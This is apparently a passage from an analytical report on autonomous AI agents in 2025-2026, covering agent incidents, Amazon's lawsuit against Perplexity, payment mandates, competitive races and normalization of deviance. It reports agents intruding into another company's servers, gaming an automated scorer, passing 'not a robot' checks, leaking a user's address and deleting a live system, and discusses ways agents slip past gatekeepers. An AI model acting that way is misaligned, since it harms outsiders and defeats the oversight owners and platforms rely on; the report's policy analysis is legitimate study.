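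The claim that the agents' behaviour became public early is also truer of some incidents than others. Hugging Face announced its break-in within days, but OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, and Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. If Hugging Face had not detected an intruder, Anthropic might still not know about any of its cases. METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people, so their clumsiness at hiding traces from people is little evidence of how well they could do it if they tried.

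So even after the revision, the delegation check still fails as a prediction, because one of the organisations best able to judge the risks did not hold back enough. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how the companies govern themselves. These measures are meant to produce caution, and they will work only if someone enforces them. This is partly a change of emphasis, since Kapoor and Narayanan always wanted regulation where careless companies escape the consequences. But people can no longer cite the care of leading AI companies as a reason to worry less about everyone else.

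The proposal works well as policy for these companies. OpenAI has assets, lawyers, an address and detailed logs, so a court can hold it to account far more easily than it could have held the owner of MJ Rathbun. The lawsuits, pauses and new rules that followed would have been impossible against an anonymous hobbyist.

### Boldness with the best models and large budgets

A hobbyist's agent wrote a nasty blog post, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and took over servers at another company. The hobbyist was arguably more careless, but OpenAI had a stronger model, weaker filters and vastly more computing power.

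Computing power matters partly because it allows more attempts. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board. The chance that at least one does so is about one in 2,000 with HurumoAI's five agents, and 86% with 20,000 agents. Copies of one model don't behave independently, so the true figure could be lower, but once one copy starts, the others are also more likely to follow.

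Scale also changed what the agents could achieve. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run. Some agents ruined their own chances of finishing their tasks to run experiments for the others, which would make no sense for an agent working alone. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, which gives some protection to owners who can't afford to let an agent reason for days.

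Just investigating the incident used about $400,000 worth of AI at METR's estimate, enough to pay HurumoAI's monthly bill for 33 years.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A hobbyist who downloads one will then have a similarly skilled model but won't be able to run tens of thousands of copies of it, though a government or a rich criminal group could. By then the leading companies will have stronger models, and someone there will have to be the first to give one access to a command line.

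## Platforms, banks and card networks as gatekeepers: Amazon against Perplexity

An owner can allow an agent to try something, but other people decide whether to deal with the agent. The neighbour who went on holiday may have told an agent to get the dishwasher repaired at any price, but the repair firm can still hang up, the shop can close the account and the bank can decline the card. These gatekeepers are the main reason to doubt that the boldest users set the level of AI power, because they can refuse an agent however careless its owner is.

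In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be downstream of the model. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudulent e-mail tricks someone into giving away a password. Restricting the model works badly because it can't tell whether a persuasive e-mail is for a fraud or a sales campaign. Spam filters and browser warnings work whether a person or an AI wrote the e-mail, and companies have spent decades improving them against human criminals. The essay also mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading for all firms, including the most reckless, when prices move too fast.

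But a gatekeeper has to be able to recognise an agent and keep it out. Amazon had trouble with both in its dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company.

### What Perplexity's agent did in customers' accounts

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the assistant to find a product and buy it. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). It uses the same links and buttons as a person, so, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, it works on a site whether or not the owner wants it there.

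Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself, that Amazon could have used to spot the assistant and block it. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking* describes Amazon's allegation that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Because Comet uses the same open-source code as Chrome, this is less of a disguise than it sounds, but it left Amazon unable to tell the agent from the customer.

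According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and Perplexity released an update that got round it within 24 hours. Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September, sent a formal demand on 31 October and sued in November. This is only Amazon's side of the dispute.

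Amazon (2025) argued in its demand letter that Perplexity was putting customers' data at risk, because Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also complained that Comet didn't offer to add products to an existing delivery, an objection unrelated to safety.

### Whose permission counts

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and a similar Californian law. Customers had agreed to let Comet into their accounts, so the case depended on whether their permission was enough when Amazon had refused.

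Amazon compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick. Perplexity replied that only its browser's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and it called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

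The appeal judges seemed unsure how to picture the situation. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter, which would have favoured Amazon. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", as reported on Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. The act applies to a person who accesses a computer, and according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges held that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person". They reasoned that the customer is therefore the person who accesses Amazon, through the customer's own computer. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

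EFF, a digital rights group, had argued for this result and welcomed it. So had the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, according to its *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. People can want strong defences outside the model and still oppose letting every website treat an unwelcome visit as computer fraud.

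Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences", as summarised by MLex (2026). This seems similar to an argument of Narayanan and Kapoor's. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. It lifted a temporary order and sent the case back to the lower court. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and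 takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. As of late September, neither company had won the case itself.

The ruling helps bold owners by protecting the maker of the tool, but it also exposes them by treating the owner as the one who acts. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now go after the users. Amazon could find them because it needs an address for deliveries, whereas MJ Rathbun's owner could stay anonymous because GitHub required no address or card. Amazon would more likely close users' accounts than sue them, since suing customers is bad for business.

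### The block on Meta's agent

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before it filed the amended complaint. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that these details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

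Amazon recognised Muse anyway. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on Meta's cloud. Its visits therefore come from Meta's computers rather than the customer's, which is a likely reason Amazon could recognise it. This could also matter in court, because the Ninth Circuit relied on customers reaching Amazon through their own computers.

An agent that runs at home is harder for platforms to spot, and if it also uses an open-weight model, its owner can avoid control by both the platform and the model's developer.

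### The gates an agent meets, and what each one checks

The company that runs the model is the only gatekeeper that can follow an agent's work step by step, but it can still misread the purpose of that work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. They had told the model they worked for a security firm and split the attack into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over about ten days, but a few of the intrusions had succeeded.

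Many websites list the bots they don't want in a public file called robots.txt, and Amazon has added several of OpenAI's bots to its file. The file isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. Sites therefore also check where a visit comes from, how fast the visitor clicks and whether it can solve a puzzle.

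Gatekeepers have to sort through a lot of automated traffic. The security company Imperva estimated that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024, and that malicious ones produced 37%. Most of these programs were simple scripts, not AI agents. Adobe measured a 4,700% rise in AI traffic to American shopping sites in the year to July 2025, but it counted people who clicked on a link in a chatbot, so the figure is poor evidence about agents that shop by themselves.

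Banks check identity most strictly. To open an account in the United States, a customer must give a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and the bank must verify who they are. An agent has none of these, so a person or company must open the account for it. After that, the bank watches for unusual payments, but it usually can't tell whether the customer or the customer's software entered the card number.

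Mastercard and Visa have introduced ways for banks and shops to recognize approved AI agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token in place of the card number. The bank can then see that an agent is paying, and the customer can withdraw the agent's access without cancelling the card. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a secret cryptographic key. Each signature works on only one site and for a short time, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere.

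A cryptographic signature is much stronger evidence of an agent's identity than a user-agent string, because anyone can fake the string but only the holder of the key can sign. A signature would have resolved Amazon's complaint that it couldn't tell who was visiting, but not the question of whether the visitor should be allowed in. Signatures also don't help detect an agent that never registers and enters an ordinary card number as a person would.

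### One purchase with a signed spending limit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, covers what an AI agent's owner allowed it to do. It relies mainly on the mandate, a statement of the owner's instructions that the owner signs with a cryptographic key. Altering a mandate afterwards invalidates the signature.

Suppose the dishwasher needs a new pump and the owner will be away. Before leaving, the owner signs a mandate that lets the agent spend up to $80 in total on a pump, at either of two named shops, by Friday. The agent finds one for $64 plus $9 delivery. The shop signs the basket, which fixes the goods and the price at $73. The agent checks the basket against the mandate and asks the owner's payment provider to release the card details. The bank then receives a separate message saying that an agent made the purchase and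 that the owner wasn't present. It can accept the payment, decline it or contact the owner.

| What the agent tries | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The pump for $73 on Wednesday | The payment goes through |
| A better pump for $95 | It fails, because the price is over the limit |
| The $73 pump from a third shop | It fails, because the owner didn't name the shop |
| A second $73 pump after the first | It fails only if someone keeps a running total |
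| A $73 pump that doesn't fit the dishwasher | The payment goes through |

The limit holds even if the agent is confused or a malicious web page has misled it, because the agent doesn't have the owner's key. This is safer than giving it the card number. But the owner writes the mandate, so the neighbour could sign one for $5,000 at any shop for anything related to the kitchen, and every check would pass. A mandate restrains a bad agent much better than a bold owner. It is mainly useful against a bold owner afterwards, as proof of who authorised what.

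### Ways round the gates

Cryptocurrency avoids the identity check. A wallet is essentially a secret key, and an agent can generate one in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets a program pay a website directly in stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar. An agent can use it to buy data or computing power without an account or card.

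An agent that pays in cryptocurrency still faces some gatekeepers. Exchanges that turn coins into dollars generally have to identify their customers, and the companies behind the largest stablecoins can freeze coins in a particular wallet. Most repair firms don't accept cryptocurrency. These limits restrict an agent that wants a dishwasher pump more than one that only needs to rent another server, and renting servers is what would let an agent grow.

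Agents can also pass as people, and tests designed to tell people from software now mostly catch less capable software. Ars Technica reported in July 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't a robot while doing an ordinary task for a user.

An agent often doesn't need to deceive anyone, because its owner lends it an identity. Comet works this way, as does OpenClaw when its user connects an e-mail account. The bank has already checked the owner and the shop has already delivered to the owner's address, so the agent inherits their trust in the owner. Criminals have long paid people to open bank accounts for them, and an agent's owner could likewise open one for the agent.

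Identity lending defeats several checks at once. Suppose a harmful agent must pass four gates, each of which would stop it 80% of the time. If the gates work independently, the agent gets past all four about once in 625 attempts. If all four rely on the same borrowed identity, the chance is closer to one in five.

A refusal works better when the agent has fewer alternatives. If 20 payment companies each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting an agent, the chance that at least one does is 64%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with the most permissive company deciding for the rest. An agent that one web host turns away can try another, but Matplotlib's maintainers could enforce their rule for contributors because there was nowhere else to contribute to the project.

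### What gatekeepers stand to gain

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Advertisements on a shopping page are worth little if only software views the page. Amazon also sells through its own agents. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, and Buy for Me, an experimental agent that completes purchases from other retailers. The article also reports that Amazon has signalled that it is open to working with outside agents in future.

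Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, since an agent that holds thousands of customers' passwords would be an attractive target. But Amazon's refusal to admit an agent is weak evidence that the agent is dangerous, and an agreement to share revenue could get the agent admitted without making it any safer. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* speculates that OpenAI's checkout service could end up as an Amazon button.

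Card networks have the opposite incentive. They earn fees on purchases, so they gain when agents buy more. They also need people to trust cards, and Visa said it had blocked $40 billion of attempted fraud in the year to September 2023. Even so, human criminals were already getting past these gatekeepers before agents could shop. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, and they lost more through bank transfers and cryptocurrency than through all other methods combined.

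Gatekeepers also mostly protect themselves and their customers. A bank cares whether the cardholder authorised a payment to rent a server, but it has little reason to ask whether the server will be used to harass a stranger. GitHub hosted the attack on Scott Shambaugh and lost nothing by it. Gatekeepers will often allow such harm to outsiders unless the law makes them liable for it.

### Gatekeepers against a far more capable agent

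The AI Futures Project expects outside controls of this kind to fail once AI is far beyond human level. Banks and websites built their checks to stop human criminals. The group thinks the gap between people and superintelligent AI could be as plain as the gap between a tree shrew and Mozart, which would leave people unable to design checks that work against it. It also expects AI labs with superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape. On that view, an AI might also persuade gatekeepers to grant it access.

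The usual answer is that defenders will have AI too. Banks can use it to spot odd payments, and software makers can use it to find flaws in their own products, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Some checks also work even when the agent is smarter than the defender. A bank can reject a $95 payment under an $80 mandate by comparing two numbers, and a smarter agent can't make the signature match as long as the cryptography and the software around it are secure.

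That is a substantial reply, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through flawed software and exposed logins. A very capable agent would presumably look for the same weaknesses in a payment system or persuade the owner to sign a larger mandate, and even perfect cryptography would not stop it from doing either.

How much defenders gain from AI also depends on whose agent they face. A bank facing a hobbyist with a downloaded model can use a closed model that is several months newer, if it has installed one. But when a leading AI company has an unreleased model, nobody outside the company has anything equal. The AI Futures Project worries mostly about agents running on such unreleased models, and the promise of stronger defenders is least convincing against them. A company could reduce the gap by giving defenders its model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but that doesn't help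 while the company is still testing the model.

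## Competition over autonomy after OpenClaw

A careful company may loosen its rules if it expects a bolder rival to take its customers. Bold users could therefore push careful ones to loosen their rules without convincing anyone that the risk is worth taking. OpenClaw is a good test because it was a hobby project with few restrictions, and within months of its success much larger companies were selling something similar.

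### From a hobby project to ChatGPT

OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, in February 2026. It did not buy the software, though some reports have called the hire an acquisition. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support. Steinberger said that OpenAI already sponsored the project (MacStories, *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*). The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* reports that Altman expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products.

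Other companies hurried out products in March. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, saying that "every single company" needs an OpenClaw strategy. Nvidia released NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure and reliable. Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people start tasks by phone in Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on their computer. Perplexity previewed Personal Computer, an agent that runs on a Mac and can read its files.

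OpenClaw was only partly responsible for this. Anthropic had released Cowork in January, and Axios reports that excitement about it sent more people to OpenClaw. Large companies were already building agents, so OpenClaw's popularity probably sped up their plans more than it changed them.

By the autumn these agents were consumer products. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, with most uses free. Three weeks later OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a summary of a blog post, counts nine prominent always-on agents by late October, including ones from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

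### Whether rivals copied the autonomy or the risk

OpenAI copied most of OpenClaw's autonomy. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each agent has its own computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and looks for useful work when nobody has given it any. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

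The default restrictions are much tighter than OpenClaw's.

| | OpenClaw | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's own computer or a rented server | A separate cloud computer that OpenAI provides |
| Access to the user's machine | Broad, with the sandbox off by default | Only with the user's permission |
| When it works unasked | It can act on any account the user has connected | It can read connected apps but not change them |
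| Approval | None needed for commands on a machine with one trusted user | Needed for purchases; an automatic check covers other risky actions |
| Who can stop it | The user, or a company whose model it relies on | The user or OpenAI |

An OpenClaw agent running at night can send the wrong e-mail if it misunderstands a chore, whereas one of OpenAI's Dots looking for work at night can only read the mailbox. Users can change some of Dots' limits, since OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells them to choose what the agent may do on its own. Other limits apply however cautious the user is. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that purchases require approval and that users must change passwords themselves. OpenClaw's developers can't impose similar limits, because anyone can edit the program.

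The March products were also marketed as safer. Perplexity presented its agent as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw. One admirer called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and said it did 90% of what OpenClaw did and was 90% more secure, though these figures are not measurements. NemoClaw protects only the OpenClaw users who install it, and they are probably not the ones who most need it.

OpenClaw itself became somewhat more cautious. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists security among the areas changed in the August release, and by October OpenClaw's documentation had separate pages on user roles, written policies and the handling of passwords and keys. But the August release also made the program easier to install, which brings in people who know less about the risks.

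So the large companies copied the autonomy and tried to remove some of the risk, but they haven't removed all of it. TechSpot reported that Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over. OpenAI was still willing to delay a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety said the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised actions. But less than a day after the delay, OpenAI launched its Dots agents on an older model instead of waiting.

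The limits have also begun to loosen. In November OpenAI added Wallet, which lets its agents make purchases for users, as Bonk (2026) reports in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*. Administrators at large companies, universities and healthcare organisations at first had to switch Dots on, but since 18 November Dots have been available unless an administrator opts out. Each employee still has to create an agent and connect it to something before delegating anything to it. But a cautious hospital that uses ChatGPT now has to opt out to keep always-on agents out, which it did not have to do a few weeks earlier.

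This is decent evidence that boldness spreads, though here it spread through the companies that choose defaults rather than users imitating one another. It is weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because OpenAI would have wanted more customers for Dots even without Muse.

### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms sell agents. Each can be careful and require approval for risky actions, or be bold and let the agent take them without approval. The table gives invented figures for one firm's yearly earnings, in millions of dollars.

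| The firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 3 |
| Bold | 8 | 4 |
| Bold, after an expected accident cost of 3 | 5 | 1 |

Without the accident cost, a firm earns more by being bold whatever its rival does, 8 instead of 6 if the rival is careful and 4 instead of 3 if the rival is bold. Both firms therefore go bold and earn 4 each, though each would have earned 6 if both had stayed careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If each bold firm has to pay an expected accident cost of 3, a firm earns more by being careful whatever its rival does. Both firms then stay careful and earn 6 each, and neither pays the accident cost.

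A smaller charge makes both firms careful only if it is above 2. At 1.5, a bold firm earns 6.5 against a careful rival and 2.5 against a bold one. Each firm then does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the market can settle with one careful firm and one bold one.

Customers can change the payoffs too. If enough businesses insist on a safe product, a careful firm with a bold rival might earn 5 instead of 3. It would then stay careful and sell to offices while the rival sold to enthusiasts. The spring of 2026 looked rather like this, with OpenClaw popular among hobbyists and its competitors promising businesses better security. In such a market, a bold firm doesn't push the careful one to take more risks, but the bold firm's own customers face the same risks as before.

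### Making the bold firm pay

The charge has to fall on the firm that took the risk. Suppose a single bold firm is enough to cause a disaster with an expected loss of 10 for each firm. If its rival is already bold, a firm ends up with −6 by going bold and −7 by staying careful, so it goes bold. Raising the loss to 100 doesn't change that choice, because the firm bears the loss either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result for a race between AI developers, in which a catastrophe that everyone shares, however large, cancels out of each developer's decision.

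Some accidents harm the firm responsible, which gives it a reason of its own to be more careful. Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage after an employee gave an agent the wrong permissions and it deleted a live system. At Meta, an in-house agent posted advice on an internal forum without approval, and an employee who followed it accidentally gave colleagues access to sensitive data. Axios describes both cases and quotes an executive who says that the engineering teams using AI most aggressively have more security incidents. The executive's company sells software delivery tools, so this is not a neutral assessment.

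Liability law is meant to give firms the same reason to be cautious when outsiders are hurt. Suppose a bold firm's agents have a 5% chance each year of causing $60 million of damage. If the firm must compensate victims in full, it would expect to pay $3 million a year, the charge in the table. If victims can trace only half of the accidents to the firm, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million, and one of the two firms may stay bold.

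For liability to deter a firm, the firm must also be able to pay. A startup with $10 million can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is only $500,000 and boldness is profitable again. A hobbyist with $20,000 in savings has an expected cost of $1,000. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof, because a court can rule against them but can't collect the money. An anonymous hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's owner may never be taken to court.

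Insurance can fix part of this. If the law requires the startup to insure itself for the full $60 million, it has to pay about $3 million a year in premiums and can no longer count on bankruptcy to limit its losses. But the insurer must be able to tell bold firms from careful ones. If it charges both of them $3 million, a careful firm earns 3 or 0 and a bold one earns 5 or 1, so the bold firm still earns more. To tell them apart, the insurer would need to examine default settings, approval steps and logs. It would also have to set its first prices largely by guesswork, because there are few past claims to learn from.

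Many countries require ordinary drivers to carry insurance, so compulsory insurance can work for private individuals. It works because cars have number plates that the police can check, whereas nobody registers an OpenClaw installation. Requiring companies that host agents to insure all their users and include the cost in the subscription would be much easier, but it would make unhosted, uninsured agents slightly cheaper by comparison.

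Customers can also punish a bold firm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which people may find out that a team ignored safety, in which case nobody adopts its product. In the two-firm example, a firm does better by being careful if its chance of being exposed and losing everything is above 25%, assuming the rival's earnings stay the same. This threat depends on having customers to lose, so it too affects firms but hardly affects hobbyists.

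### More competitors, and competitors who know more

The two-firm game leaves out how many firms there are and what they know about one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

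In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which grows with the number of teams n and with enmity e. It shrinks as µ grows, because skipping precautions helps less when capability matters more.

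The table uses the model's formulas with full enmity and µ = 2, so differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as skipping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak can compensate by taking risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader skips precautions if the second team is close behind.

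Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

Later work complicates Armstrong and colleagues' result about knowledge. The abstract of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* describes two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The longer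 a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an informal truce. Secrecy looks better in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the teams choose once and can't respond to each other. Makers of agents release new versions constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond fits them better.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms always race when the risk of disaster is low, that only restraint is stable when it is high, and that either can happen in between. They assume firms care only about their own profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also took account of harm to society. Liability would have roughly that effect. Most agent accidents today pose little risk to the firm's own survival, which puts agent makers in the part of the model where firms race.

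"Racing to the Precipice" fits the agent market only loosely. Several assistants can succeed at once, so one company's success harms the others much less. The paper's advice to encourage teams to merge is also hard to apply here. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, a result that also favours mergers. But even if OpenAI had bought OpenClaw and shut it down, other people could have continued with the published code. The parameter µ from "Racing to the Precipice" may be more useful. If customers choose an agent mainly for the quality of its model, a company gains little by skipping approvals, so being careful puts it at little disadvantage.

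### Self-driving cars and social media

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect races of this kind to be manageable. They blame them partly on customers' difficulty in judging safety. Regulators can respond with inspections, liability, or labels and certificates that make safety visible. Customers have this difficulty with agents. A ChatGPT user can see that a dot asks before buying something, but can't tell how often the automatic check misses a harmful action.

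They cite Waymo's success over the more aggressive Cruise and Uber in self-driving cars as evidence that safety can benefit a company, and they believe safety helped cause that success. Tesla is a difficult case for this argument because they describe it as aggressive too, noting that critics accuse it of using customers as testers. In 2025 they could say only that Tesla faced lawsuits and scrutiny and that the eventual consequences were unclear.

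Four companies are a small sample. Cruise is the best example of a careless firm losing, but it fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so its case doesn't show that the market alone punishes carelessness. In terms of the two-firm game, the regulator imposed the charge. No agent maker needs a licence that a regulator could revoke after a bad accident.

Tesla may also be the closest comparison for AI agents. Waymo operates its own cars, so people know whom to blame for a crash. Tesla sells cars to owners who are supposed to supervise them, and after a crash the company and the driver can blame each other. A company that sells an agent and tells users to review its work can likewise blame the user when the agent makes a mistake.

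Narayanan and Kapoor's counterexample is social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and market forces didn't prevent this, although critics blamed the algorithms for many social harms. Researchers still disagree about those harms, whereas a car crash damages the company's reputation at once. Transport safety standards have also had a century to develop, and people didn't hold car makers responsible for safety in the early decades either.

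Agents run by large companies mostly resemble cars in that their failures, such as a leaked address or a deleted system, are specific events at specific times, and the company has the logs. If lawmakers and courts act on that evidence, liability and reputation have a fair chance of making caution worthwhile for the companies that sell these products.

Other harms from the same products are more like those of social media. An agent might steer its user towards slightly worse purchases, or millions of agents might fill inboxes and phone lines with unwanted messages. No single incident would be bad enough to sue over, and it would be hard to show how much of the total harm each company had caused. The competition is also similar, since each company gains if people rely on its agent all day. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026), a summary of an Axios article, describes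 an agent called Instinct that connects to its user's messages, screen, audio and location. A rival that asks for less access may seem less helpful long before anyone can measure the harm from the extra access.

When an agent that a hobbyist runs at home harms someone, the victim may know exactly what happened and when, as Scott Shambaugh did, and still have no way to find the owner.

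## What people did after agents failed in public

Kapoor and Narayanan expect small, visible failures to make people more careful before large ones become possible. But most risky choices don't end in a visible failure, and people who get away with one may conclude that it was safe, a process called normalization of deviance. Replit in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 both had failures public enough to compare what each company did before and after.

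### How a risk comes to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers found that the gas had eroded the seals, which the design didn't allow for. Those shuttles came back safely, so NASA and its contractor judged the damage acceptable and kept flying.

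You On AI Encyclopedia's *Normalization of Deviance* divides the process into observation, assessment, normalization and a shift in the baseline. Engineers then compare each flight with the last damaged one instead of with the original design. This can happen without anyone making a decision that looks reckless at the time.

The mistake is partly statistical. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even if every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe launches in a row would have a 38% chance of happening, so the safe flights were weak evidence that the risk was lower than 4%.

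The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison discussed in December 2025 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Models don't reliably follow their users' instructions, yet companies let them take consequential actions and gradually drop human checks because nothing has gone wrong. Rehberger writes that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison wondered whether anyone would care before a prompt injection attack caused real economic harm.

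The theory fits individual users well. Suppose an unsupervised agent has a 5% chance each year of seriously harming its owner. After three years, 86% of owners have had no such harm, and they outnumber the others six to one when a newcomer asks a forum whether these agents are safe. This tally may leave out harm to outsiders entirely, because the owner may never hear of it.

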